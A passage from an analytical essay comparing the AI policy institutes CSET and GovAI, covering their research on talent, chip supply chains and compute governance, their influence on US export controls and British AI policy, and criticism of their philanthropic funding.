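| How can countries, or AI systems, cooperate? | 0 | 4 |
| What will happen next, and how soon? | 1 | 2 |
| What does the public think? | 0 | 1 |
| Other, including overviews of the field | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 34 | 30 |

Some works could go in more than one row. *The Chipmakers*, for instance, counts as a work on people because it covers the chip industry's workforce. The CSET sample also has gaps around January, May and August 2020, so differences of one or two works mean little.

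The large differences are clear enough, though. Of CSET's 34 publications, 27 are in the first four rows. This agrees with Toner's recollection to 80,000 Hours in 2025 that CSET began with the inputs to AI progress, doing a lot of work on talent and some on data before turning to semiconductors.

The largest number in the table is the 12 works on people, and Remco Zwetsloot, who belonged to both institutes, wrote or co-wrote eight of them. The first was *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019). Without him, CSET might have published less about visas. He also worked on the subject with GovAI researchers, who were three of his six co-authors on *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of where AI researchers want to live and work.

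CSET studied talent with the aim of keeping the United States competitive, and mostly recommended looser immigration rules. In one brief, its researchers found that 66% of the 50 American start-ups *Forbes* had called the most promising in AI in 2019 had at least one immigrant founder. They suggested lifting some immigration restrictions. In *The Chipmakers*, CSET concluded that such restrictions conflicted directly with American efforts to secure the supply of chips.

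### Checking what China spends

In a CSET memo of December 2019, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold used public sources to estimate the Chinese government's spending on AI research. American officials and commentators had been quoting very large figures for Chinese spending on AI, and one speaker at an Air Force event had predicted at least $70 billion by 2020. Acharya and Arnold concluded that the government was spending heavily, but perhaps not as heavily as some had thought.

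The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* reports that the researchers had only "low to moderate confidence" in their estimate, because the data were sparse and they had to make many assumptions. But they had moderate to high confidence in ruling out the higher figures. That could help an official decide how alarmed to be, even without a reliable total. The memo also shows that a national-security think tank doesn't always make the rival look stronger.

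Other early CSET work on China dealt with how the country acquired foreign knowledge. One brief covered 208 professional associations of Chinese people living abroad, which the Chinese government encourages to transfer technology to China. Another described the China Scholarship Council, the state's main scholarship body. Neither brief is mainly about AI, but a researcher concerned with strategic competition has good reason to study both subjects, because people take much of what they know about a technology with them when they move.

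### GovAI's wider spread

GovAI's subjects are harder to summarise, partly because Dafoe had declined to set researchers' priorities. The largest group concerned the conduct of AI companies and researchers. In *The Windfall Clause*, for example, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that companies promise to give away a substantial part of their profits if AI ever earns them an extremely large share of the world economy. Dafoe thought such promises were easier to make before anyone knows who will win.

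Toby Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Computer security specialists often favour publishing software flaws because its maintainers can then fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that one can't assume the same for AI research. A company can patch a program in days, but a society may have no quick way to protect itself against, say, a better technique for manipulating people.

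The work on war was often abstract. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe studied how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides spend more. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra spending favoured attackers at first and defenders later. To see why, suppose in a simplified case that each side independently finds a share *p* of the flaws in a program. The attacker can exploit only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which are *p*(1 − *p*) of the total. That share grows until each side finds half the flaws, then shrinks towards zero. If AI makes searching cheaper for everyone, the danger may therefore rise before it falls.

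Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI, covering automation at work, international cooperation and which organisations people trusted to develop and regulate the technology. CSET's surveys from the same period asked specialists about their own careers and plans. In one, CSET found that most American AI professionals were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon AI projects. The choice of whom to ask follows fairly directly from the founding frames, because a government needs to know what specialists want if it is competing for them, and needs the public's consent if it is regulating a dangerous technology.

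Dafoe's 2018 agenda had a section on race dynamics, but none of the 30 works is mainly about a race between AI developers. GovAI's researchers addressed the subject indirectly, through papers on cooperation, verification and rivalry between states. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them from DeepMind, proposed that AI researchers deliberately build systems that can cooperate with people and with each other. That work led to a $15 million philanthropic foundation.

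The two profiles always overlapped somewhat. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI strategy, one of GovAI's best-known early works, included an index of any country's AI potential and could easily pass for a CSET report. CSET soon took up accidents, and by January 2022 it had published four short papers in a series on AI safety and a policy brief on the growing damage from malfunctions. Extending the count by two years would therefore leave CSET with fewer empty rows.

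### Why a few machines matter

*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) made CSET's early case about chips in five pages. AI developers train their systems on specialised chips that do the necessary arithmetic much faster and with less energy than ordinary processors. Training a leading system then could cost tens of millions of dollars even on such chips, and many times more on older or less specialised ones. A country without access to the best chips could still do AI research, but it would pay far more for each result.

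No country can make the best chips alone. Khan divided the industry into eight parts: basic research, design software, chip design, manufacturing equipment, materials, factories, assembly and testing, and distribution. Companies in different countries dominate different parts. A choke point is a part with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny the product to everyone else.

Manufacturing equipment is the most concentrated part of the chip supply chain. A factory builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film of material, a lithography machine uses light to print a pattern on it, and another machine etches the pattern into the film. Other machines check the result. Engineers label each generation of chips by a length in nanometres. Newer generations have smaller numbers and fit more transistors into the same area. Printing the finest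 patterns takes light of a very short wavelength, which is extremely hard to produce and focus.

| Item | Main suppliers in 2019 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML, in the Netherlands, alone | Chips at 5 nanometres and below |
| Argon fluoride immersion lithography | ASML, and Nikon in Japan | Chips from 45 down to 7 nanometres |
| Deposition, etching and process control | American and Japanese companies | The steps before and after printing |
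| Design software | American companies | Laying out a chip's circuits |

A single EUV machine cost more than $100 million in 2019. Toner said in 2025 that ASML flies each one to Taiwan in several jumbo jets, and that nobody else can make them. Design software is a choke point for a similar reason. Engineers need it because a modern chip has billions of transistors, far too many to arrange by hand. A rival supplier would have to match decades of work before any chip designer would trust its program.

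China's best factory could make 14-nanometre chips using imported machines. Khan calculated that without imported lithography tools and other advanced equipment, Chinese production would eventually fall back to 90 nanometres at best, while leading AI chips used 16 nanometres or less. He thought China was very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years, mainly because it had too few engineers with the know-how that those at established companies had learned only by doing the work. Money and blueprints were lesser obstacles.

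Khan's forecast runs to the end of 2029, so it is too early to say whether he was right. He was unsure how long a concerted Chinese effort would take.

### What controls were supposed to achieve

Khan suggested that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could together restrict China's access to lithography machines, so that it would keep importing advanced chips from America and its allies. Those countries could then cut off the supply later. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* later described the aim as "maintaining China's advanced chip dependence", and added materials and licensed chip designs to the list of choke points.

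Export rules already covered lithography equipment for chips at 45 nanometres and below, but governments often granted licences. Khan described a stricter policy of refusing nearly all applications from China. If the Dutch would not join, the Americans and Japanese could restrict deposition, etching and process control equipment instead.

He also explained why a wider ban would do little good. A Chinese company was working on lithography tools for 90-nanometre chips, and banning foreign tools would give it customers. Chips that old were also so slow that denying them would hardly improve security.

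The memo describes the disadvantages of controls in some detail. By CSET's figures, the share of revenue that the main equipment makers earned in China ranged from 15% for ASML to 30% for Applied Materials, the largest of them. They would lose at least some of those sales. They might also move operations to countries without controls, as American satellite companies had done under earlier rules, and China might retaliate. Khan left the final weighing of these disadvantages to a later report.

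Khan took part of his theory from GovAI, citing a forthcoming paper by Dafoe and Ding to explain why a country should worry about depending on a few foreign suppliers. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* argued that a company importing a scarce part does not count the danger that its whole country might be cut off, so the state has a reason to step in. GovAI hoped the paper would steer policymakers away from "especially unhelpful rivalrous industrial policies". Khan used the same reasoning to find out where China was weakest. Both uses are valid, because a theory of dependence can help a government resist foreign pressure or apply pressure to others, depending on which question the reader wants to answer.

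GovAI's researchers were more skeptical of export controls at the time. In a 2019 article for *War on the Rocks*, Jade Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued from history that such controls are a poor tool for technologies like AI unless governments use them carefully, and that even then they have only a niche use. They were discussing AI in general, as Toner had in her testimony that June. Chips are a better target for controls than software, for reasons GovAI's researchers later explained.

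### Controlling the machines or the chips

By 2025 the US government was restricting sales to China of both chipmaking machines and the most advanced chips. Toner stressed to 80,000 Hours that these were two policies, though people often spoke of "chip controls" as if they were one, and that CSET's research had mostly been about the machines. Her test for any control was to ask what the buyer would do instead. A country that stops selling light bulbs to a rival only hurts itself, because the rival will buy them elsewhere, but a rival cut off from EUV machines has no other supplier.

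She thought the case for restricting China's access to chipmaking machines was straightforward, because such restrictions slow China's efforts to build its own chip industry and keep the country dependent on American chips without doing much damage to its economy. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was surprised when she said this did not antagonise China much. She answered that Chinese leaders had assumed since at least 2015 that Washington would try to cut them off, and that American action against the companies ZTE and Huawei had already confirmed this belief. She was less sure about the effect of restricting the chips themselves.

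Controls on chipmaking machines keep China buying American chips, which conflicts with controls on the chips themselves. A government can sensibly adopt both if it first wants leverage and then decides to use it, since refusing to sell chips works only while the buyer can't make good ones. But refusing to sell them gives up the dependence that CSET had set out to preserve, and gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to pay for inferior domestic chips until those improve.

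Whether the trade is worth making depends on its purpose, and Toner complained that the stated purpose kept changing. Officials first cited the Chinese military and human rights abuses, but drones carry small chips rather than the huge ones in data centres, and facial recognition software does not need thousands of those either. The next stated purpose was to stop China from building very advanced AI systems. Toner thought this made the most sense, because such systems do require large numbers of the best chips. Later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market, which would make selling chips to China a success.

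Toner also thought the argument about chips had distracted officials from the machines used to make them. She had heard colleagues ask why the government was granting so many licences for this equipment, and judged that it had not applied the controls very rigorously. If she is right, Washington has neglected equipment controls, which are simpler and better supported, to focus on chip controls, whose purpose it couldn't agree on.

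### Compute as a way to govern AI

GovAI's researchers asked what else the concentration of chips made possible. One of the four main questions GovAI now lists is how decisions about access to compute can shape outcomes. The fullest answer is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which several GovAI researchers helped write with people from universities and AI companies. The paper argues that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other things AI needs.

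Computing power is *detectable* because training or running AI on a large scale takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. By contrast, a team inventing a better algorithm needs little more than an office, and nobody outside could tell what it was doing.

Compute is also *excludable*, meaning that a supplier can deny it to someone. A chip is a physical object that only one customer can hold at a time, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are files, and once somebody has copied them, no authority can recall every copy. This distinction was missing from the debate in 2019, when Toner told Congress's commissioners that nobody could keep AI within a country's borders.

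Compute is *quantifiable*, unlike the cleverness of an algorithm, so a government can write rules about it in numbers. The compute used to train a system is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A regulator could require developers to report any training run above some total, and could check those reports against their chip purchases and electricity bills.

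Khan had already described the *concentrated supply chain*, in which a few companies dominate chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication, and others cannot quickly increase production when demand rises. CSET concluded that America and its allies could deny a rival access to parts of this chain. The 2024 paper argued that a government could learn where most of the world's AI chips had gone by dealing with only a handful of companies.

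They argued that these properties could give a government several powers. One is *visibility*, the ability to track who is developing and using advanced AI, which requires records of chips and large training runs. Another is *allocation*, the ability to influence who builds which systems and when. Allocation goes much further, and might mean giving researchers cheap access to compute for safety work, or denying compute to a company that had behaved recklessly.

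These properties may not last. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute, a reporting threshold set today will later miss dangerous systems, and lowering it will mean monitoring many more people. Detectability also depends on developers gathering their chips in one place. In 2025 *WIRED* described Collective-1, a language model trained on chips scattered around the world. A hidden network of this kind would be much harder to find than a data centre, though Collective-1 does not show that anyone could train a frontier system that way unnoticed.

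Allocation also raises again the hardest problem in Dafoe's agenda, which is that a would-be dictator would want the same power. Visibility is safer to start with, because an official who knows where the chips are can still leave decisions about them to a court or a parliament.

### Where the two questions lead

People who want America to stay ahead and people who want to prevent a catastrophe can both support controls on lithography machines. If China built a complete chip supply chain of its own, Washington would lose its leverage, and a future national or international regulator could no longer learn where the chips were from a small number of companies. Both groups also have reason to want better records of who buys advanced chips and to close the gaps that smugglers use.

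GovAI and strategists concerned with China disagree about American companies. Export controls do nothing about a developer in California that trains a dangerous system in its own data centre with chips it bought legally. The strategists see that data centre as part of America's lead. GovAI thinks it needs as much monitoring as one in Shanghai, and perhaps more, since American companies have the most compute.

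Sales to third countries raise different questions for each. Toner discussed reports that the United Arab Emirates would get hundreds of thousands of advanced American chips. She dismissed the companies' argument that China would supply the country if America didn't, because China could not make such chips. She objected that the UAE is an autocracy that bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. An analyst starting from compute governance would also ask whether anyone outside the country could see what its government trained on the chips. That concern would extend to a friendly democracy that let no one inspect its data centres, but Toner's objection would not.

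The largest difference concerns China. If the purpose is to stay ahead, refusing chips to China is useful for as long as the refusal holds. If the purpose is to make AI development visible everywhere, the same refusal can make that harder, because China eventually has to take part, and a Chinese government that expects every count of its chips to guide the next round of sanctions has good reason to hide them. This doesn't prove that the controls are a mistake, since a country with no chips needs no inspection, and Chinese officials might refuse inspections anyway.

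CSET's researchers also thought about more than advantage. CSET's *AI Chips* (2020) promised later work on how America's lead could help to "ensure beneficial development and adoption" of AI. That September, Khan and Carrick Flynn, who had helped to set up GovAI, recommended that several countries impose joint controls on equipment and advanced chips to protect international security and human rights. But they addressed this to the next American president, as one of five recommendations for keeping the country's leadership in AI.

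### Three thousand Chinese military contracts

CSET's study of the Chinese military's purchases of AI, which Toner described in 2025, is probably the best example of the centre's work that others find hard to imitate. The People's Liberation Army publishes many of its requests and contracts in Chinese for suppliers. CSET's researchers collected almost 3,000 that concerned AI. They used language models to extract the details, tested cheaper models against more expensive ones, and checked the results. Toner thought a single researcher would struggle to do this. The centre's translators and China specialists then worked out what the documents meant.

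The researchers wanted to know who was supplying China's army. The country's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to bring private companies and civilian universities into defence work, but American officials had argued for years about whether it was real or mostly a slogan. According to Toner, the contracts showed that the suppliers included smaller and newer firms, and universities without long-standing links to the military, as well as the giant state-owned companies that have traditionally armed China.

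That is useful evidence that the policy has had some effect, but the army presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases out of public notices, so the sample may make civilian suppliers look more important than they are. Contracts also show only what the army agreed to buy, not whether it received the goods or whether they worked.

A companion report, *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), examined what the army wanted. Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul read thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, searching them for technology to help commanders gather information, communicate and choose targets. An earlier CSET brief had done something similar, comparing what the American and Chinese militaries each bought between April and November 2020. Repeating the exercise lets the centre follow how the army's priorities change.

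The army's requests also help to test Toner's argument about chips. She had doubted that controls on data-centre chips would affect the Chinese military much, because so much of its equipment runs on small chips. She is probably right if the army mostly wants better sensors and drones, but if it wants large models to advise its commanders, officials' first justification for the controls was stronger than it seemed.

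## How each reached government

CSET reached the US government mainly through national security officials, and several of its staff became officials themselves. GovAI had better access to the British government and to AI companies, largely through people it had trained or employed. Critics have complained that one foundation paid for much of this access.

### Five routes into government

The most visible route is testimony, in which a congressional committee invites a researcher to submit a written statement and answer questions in public. In a report on its first three years, CSET counted a dozen such invitations, including some from the intelligence committees of both houses. An invitation shows that a committee's staff thought the witness worth hearing, but it rarely shows what the members did afterwards.

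Private briefings are far more common than testimony. CSET had given policymakers 200 briefings by May 2020, eight months after it published its first papers. CSET (2023) counted more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies that year. Early audiences included the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Melissa Flagg, a Pentagon research official who became a CSET fellow, said she had more data and analysis available at the centre than in the Pentagon. That would explain the demand, though CSET chose the quotation for its own report. Nobody publishes minutes of these meetings, so outsiders can seldom tell what came of them.

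Congressional staff sometimes ask for help with a bill. CSET's experts advised on provisions of one intelligence bill and two annual defence bills that became law. The centre did not name the provisions, so readers can't compare its advice with the final text.

An institute can also lend staff to government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits for jobs that need special knowledge. The lender usually keeps paying the salary, and the agency may reimburse it. Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's first papers on chips, went on loan to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. A CSET fellowship also placed one of the institute's analysts, Tina Huang, in the office of a member of Congress with a leading role on AI.

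Finally, staff leave for government jobs. CSET employed 95 staff and 78 students in its first three years, and 19 of them, about one in nine, went into public service. Former employees can act on what they learned without anyone at the institute asking them to. This is probably the most powerful route but also the hardest to credit to an institute, because these people might have done the same without having worked there.

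### From the first papers to the chip controls of October 2022

Khan's first paper on chips, in 2019, was mostly about the machines that make them. The following April, he and Carrick Flynn published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* with the Brookings Institution, an older Washington think tank. Khan and Flynn (2020) estimated that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stopped selling China advanced chipmaking machines, China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% if more advanced chips counted for more. But they wanted these countries and their allies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use, because otherwise Chinese buyers would turn to Chinese factories.

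Khan gave the same advice at greater length in a January 2021 CSET brief. He set out the options as a decision tree. A government would first control the machines, materials and software that Chinese factories needed. If that kept China dependent on imported chips, the government could then refuse chips to particular users, such as the army, or for particular uses, such as designing nuclear weapons.

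Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He had been struck by that year's research on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve as developers train them with more compute. In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said he had believed this when he joined the White House in 2021 but couldn't yet prove it to anyone.

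Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked at the White House from February or March 2021 (accounts differ) until June 2022. He oversaw policy on technology and national security at the NSC and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly.

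Buchanan stayed for all four years of the Biden administration. The Knight First Amendment Institute's biography, *Ben Buchanan*, lists him as the NSC's director for technology and national security and as the White House special adviser on AI. He still held the second post in December 2024, when he spoke at an event recorded in *International AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

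Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls began with a small group who arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power mattered. He named himself, Khan, Tarun Chhabra, Teddy Collins and Chris McGuire, so at least two of the five came from CSET. Most of their colleagues were busy with Covid, Afghanistan and later Ukraine, but the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave them "a lot of rope". They then had to win over other departments. Buchanan remembered someone telling him in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but that the government dealt in practice. He thought some of the delay was fair, since the group wanted to deny a huge country an important technology and cut off a very large American company from its customers there.

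CSET kept publishing while the departments argued. Its June 2022 paper *Silicon Twist* examined who was supplying the Chinese military with AI chips. It identified seven Chinese companies selling the military American-designed chips, and none of these companies was on the Commerce Department's two main blacklists. CSET concluded that probably none of the chips sold to the military had needed an export licence. The paper recommended new controls, made jointly with allies.

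The administration announced its controls on 7 October 2022, after news of some of them came out in September. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The table compares the controls with Khan's brief, using Buchanan's recollections and the description of the rule in Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

| | Khan's brief for CSET, January 2021 | The controls of October 2022 |
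|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Refuse nearly all licences for advanced machines, above all for lithography | Restrict American-made machines for producing advanced logic chips |
| Advanced chips | Allow most commercial sales, but refuse military and abusive uses | Require a licence for every Chinese buyer, and normally refuse it |
| Allies | Act together, and avoid acting alone where others can supply China | Restrict American companies, and negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese about theirs |

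There is good evidence that CSET argued early for controlling chipmaking machines, that it briefed the bureau responsible for export controls, and that two of its researchers pressed for the policy from inside the White House. It is much harder to show that CSET's papers caused the rule. Officials following Khan's brief would have kept allowing sales of most commercial chips to China. The stricter chip policy is closer to Buchanan's view that computing power decides who leads in AI, and he says he wanted to be as aggressive as possible. But he did not get the blanket ban on chipmaking machines, including foreign ones, that he would have preferred to negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese.

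CSET therefore probably influenced government more through its people than through its papers. This fits Dafoe's field-building model, though the best evidence for that model comes from CSET, a security think tank, rather than from his own.

Nobody can say what would have happened without CSET. Buchanan also gave credit to Sullivan and to the scaling research, which came from an AI company. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the rule and made the importance of AI obvious, so a later administration might well have restricted the chips anyway. The most likely effect of CSET's alumni was to bring about the controls earlier.

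### Other claims of influence in Washington

CSET also says its research "laid part of the groundwork" for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. Buchanan gives this claim some support, since he named Khan and Chhabra as the people inside the White House who deserved credit for the act. But many people wanted more chip factories in America, and supporting them required no knowledge of AI.

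There is less evidence that CSET influenced policy on American investment in Chinese technology companies. CSET published a study of American investment in Chinese AI companies and lists outbound investment among the subjects on which it offered officials new frameworks. Toner also says its staff questioned officials about enforcement. Buchanan thought critics of the chip controls should have asked similar questions, because the Commerce bureau was chronically short of money. CSET's questions may have led to a more workable rule, but both accounts of this work come from CSET, and no official has publicly confirmed them.

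Matheny made a similar claim for RAND after he took over there. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a White House order on AI due the following week. He had reason to be generous about his own staff's work, but he also had recent experience of the offices concerned.

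### GovAI in the companies and in London

GovAI's researchers had close contact with AI companies before they had much with governments. Dafoe and Jade Leung both left to join AI companies, Leung as OpenAI's governance lead. More recently, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its researchers gave companies feedback on their safety frameworks and helped policymakers understand them. In these documents, a developer says what level of risk would be unacceptable and how it will stay below that level.

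Doing both helps officials, who can hear from someone who knows how the documents came about. But it also means that GovAI helps explain rules it helped improve, for companies that employ some of its alumni and affiliates. Its researchers have still been willing to criticise the companies. In 2025 they published an analysis that raised concerns about companies' plans to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a risky model first. CSET also had company contacts, and in July 2023 it ran a workshop with Google DeepMind on the risks of the most advanced systems.

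GovAI's best-known contribution to the British debate was *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published in July 2023. Markus Anderljung of GovAI led it, with co-authors who included Leung and others at AI companies. They defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. They argued that ordinary product rules would work poorly for such models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and its abilities can spread widely. They proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report what they are building, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

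The British government was using the same vocabulary within months. It had a Frontier AI Taskforce by that autumn and held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November. Officials may have taken the term from the paper, but AI companies were also using it, and some of the paper's authors worked at those companies, so it is difficult to say who influenced whom.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government said that developers' ability to build powerful systems was outpacing their ability to make them safe, and concluded that governments needed their own technical expertise. GovAI had spent five years training people to think about such systems, and its alumni had worked in the companies that built them.

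Leung is the clearest example. The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced her as its chief technology officer in its *Fourth progress report* in spring 2024. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him and to the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*. Her role as adviser is to help the country benefit from AI and prepare for its effects. GovAI's page *Jade Leung* still lists her as an affiliate and includes *Frontier AI Regulation* among her main publications.

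However, Leung came to government from OpenAI, and for a technical post that probably mattered at least as much as having helped to found a research group. Her appointment shows that the British government trusted someone with GovAI's concerns, but it isn't enough to show that the government adopted GovAI's policies. *Our First Year*, which she wrote with Ilott, the institute's director, begins the institute's history with the Bletchley governments' warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", so those concerns were already official language when she took the job.

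GovAI has since used most of the routes that CSET used. In 2025 it lent staff to Britain's technology department and to the OECD, and some of its visiting researchers joined the AI Security Institute. That November, Leung spoke at a GovAI event in London, as did a government minister and people from DeepMind and Anthropic. Anderljung served as a vice-chair in drawing up the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, which gave him a formal part in writing rules for AI companies. CSET has not shown that its advice on American bills gave it as much of a role.

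### Fellows paid from outside

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Remco Zwetsloot co-founded in 2022, places fellows in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid for the first group.

Politico brought Horizon to wide attention in autumn 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Horizon fellows were then working for the three senators leading work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies. Others worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments, and at RAND and CSET. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for people to write laws while an interested party paid them. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation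 had once given OpenAI $30 million.

Other critics worried more about which AI issues would get lawmakers' attention. The AI researcher Deborah Raji feared the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licences would protect the largest companies from competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written a White House statement on people's rights in relation to AI, said Congress might give the subject only "one shot".

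Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon neither screened applicants for their views on long-term risk nor steered them to particular offices, and that he would prefer Congress to have enough experts of its own. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. He denied that the foundation or its grantees were seeking money, and argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost the largest companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any return on his Anthropic investment to charity.

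There is some evidence for each side. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". This counts against the claim that nobody looked at applicants' beliefs, although the same document says that fellows need not share any particular worldview. But the work described by two congressional committees does not sound like a distraction from the ordinary business of Congress. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the House Science Committee said its fellow helped to promote innovation and American competitiveness.

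Horizon has also placed fellows in more Republican congressional offices than Democratic ones, nine to six in the Washington Examiner's later count. The newspaper found two fellows who had worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. A person close to the institute said fellows disagreed about these controls and some were sceptical of effective altruism. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

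Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, extended the complaint to the executive branch in 2024. In letters to federal agencies, he wrote that the Biden administration's borrowing of outside staff raised "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were serving their organisations' funders. He named Moskovitz and said large AI companies were pursuing an anti-competitive agenda from inside the government.

The Washington Examiner made a similar case against Matheny and Buchanan in April 2026, publishing details from Buchanan's hiring documents. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's funding, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. Chhabra, another member of the White House group, has since argued for the controls on Anthropic's behalf, including in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.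 Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

Khan first proposed controls in 2019, and Buchanan published his argument about computing power in summer 2020, before Anthropic had raised any money. Anthropic therefore can't have been the source of the idea, whatever it later gained from the controls. The documents suggest that taxpayers ultimately paid Buchanan's salary, since the government reimbursed Georgetown, unlike the salaries of the Horizon fellows, which came from outside the government.

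A better version of the complaint is that a foundation with enough money can make one group of people much easier for officials to find than another, even if everyone involved is sincere. The Examiner itself noted that donors often back people who already agree with them. In 2023 Raji described her own side, which focused mainly on civil rights, as less coordinated than the network Open Philanthropy financed. Her allies held a briefing on Capitol Hill that September, but they had no comparable supply of paid people to offer understaffed senators. Horizon published its fellows' names on its website, which helps readers see where they went but doesn't correct the imbalance.

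### What each capital wanted

The security frame helped win support in Washington before 2023. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that one could support the chip controls without believing in AGI, and that officials had justified them by pointing to uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking. If the group had asked for the same controls to prevent a loss of control over AI, it would have had to persuade the whole government of a risk that official advisers had dismissed in 2016. Nobody tried, so this is an inference, but I know of no case in those years where Washington adopted such a large measure on catastrophic-risk grounds alone.

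After ChatGPT's release, officials became more willing to listen to warnings of catastrophe. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had served in the White House with Matheny, drafted a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND said he had asked them to keep it private because it was unfinished. That September Alstott testified about existential risks from AI, especially those involving biology, and Senator Mitt Romney said such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Even then, the warning came from a former White House official at an institute that had advised the armed forces for decades, and it concerned a danger security officials already recognised.

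London's choice depended partly on what Britain could do. It could hire experts, test models and invite other governments to a summit, and people who had studied the risks of advanced AI were useful for all of that. It could not have cut China off from advanced chips by itself. The United States could influence the supply of chips and had a large security establishment looking for ways to compete with China, so it had more use for Khan and Buchanan. CSET's greatest success also came just before ChatGPT, while GovAI's British access came mostly after it, so it is hard to separate differences between the two capitals from differences between 2022 and 2023.

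Government demand for a think tank's work can also disappear. *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) quotes a former official from the first Trump and Biden administrations as saying, "Export controls aren't in vogue". CSET's researchers still had their data and their contacts in the agencies, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was making deals directly with the president. When Trump was asked in August 2025 whether Nvidia could sell China a weaker version of its next chip, he said of Huang, "I think he's coming to see me again about that".

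## How far the two have converged since 2023

By late 2026 CSET and GovAI shared much of their vocabulary, and both studied the use of AI to do AI research. They still gave governments different advice about slowing AI development. GovAI wanted governments to be able to restrain every leading developer, including American ones, while CSET had pointed out how America could slow its competitors. Since 2023 CSET has moved more than GovAI, and RAND more than either.

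The table treats vocabulary, people, research questions and recommendations separately, because two institutes can grow alike in one and stay apart in another.

| Measure | What full convergence would look like | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A reader could not tell from a page of text which institute had published it | Close, though "security" still has two meanings |
| People | Both would hire from the same pool for the same jobs | Close at the top, much less so among the staff |
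| Questions | Both would divide their research under roughly the same headings | One major subject in common, most others separate |
| Recommendations | An official would get the same advice from either | Similar on disclosure, different on slowing development |

Some of the similarity predates 2023. Danzig wrote for the national security community when he argued for shared controls on dangerous technology, but he added in the CNAS (2018) summary that his recommendations should have implications for "all discussion about control of dangerous new technologies".

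### Vocabulary

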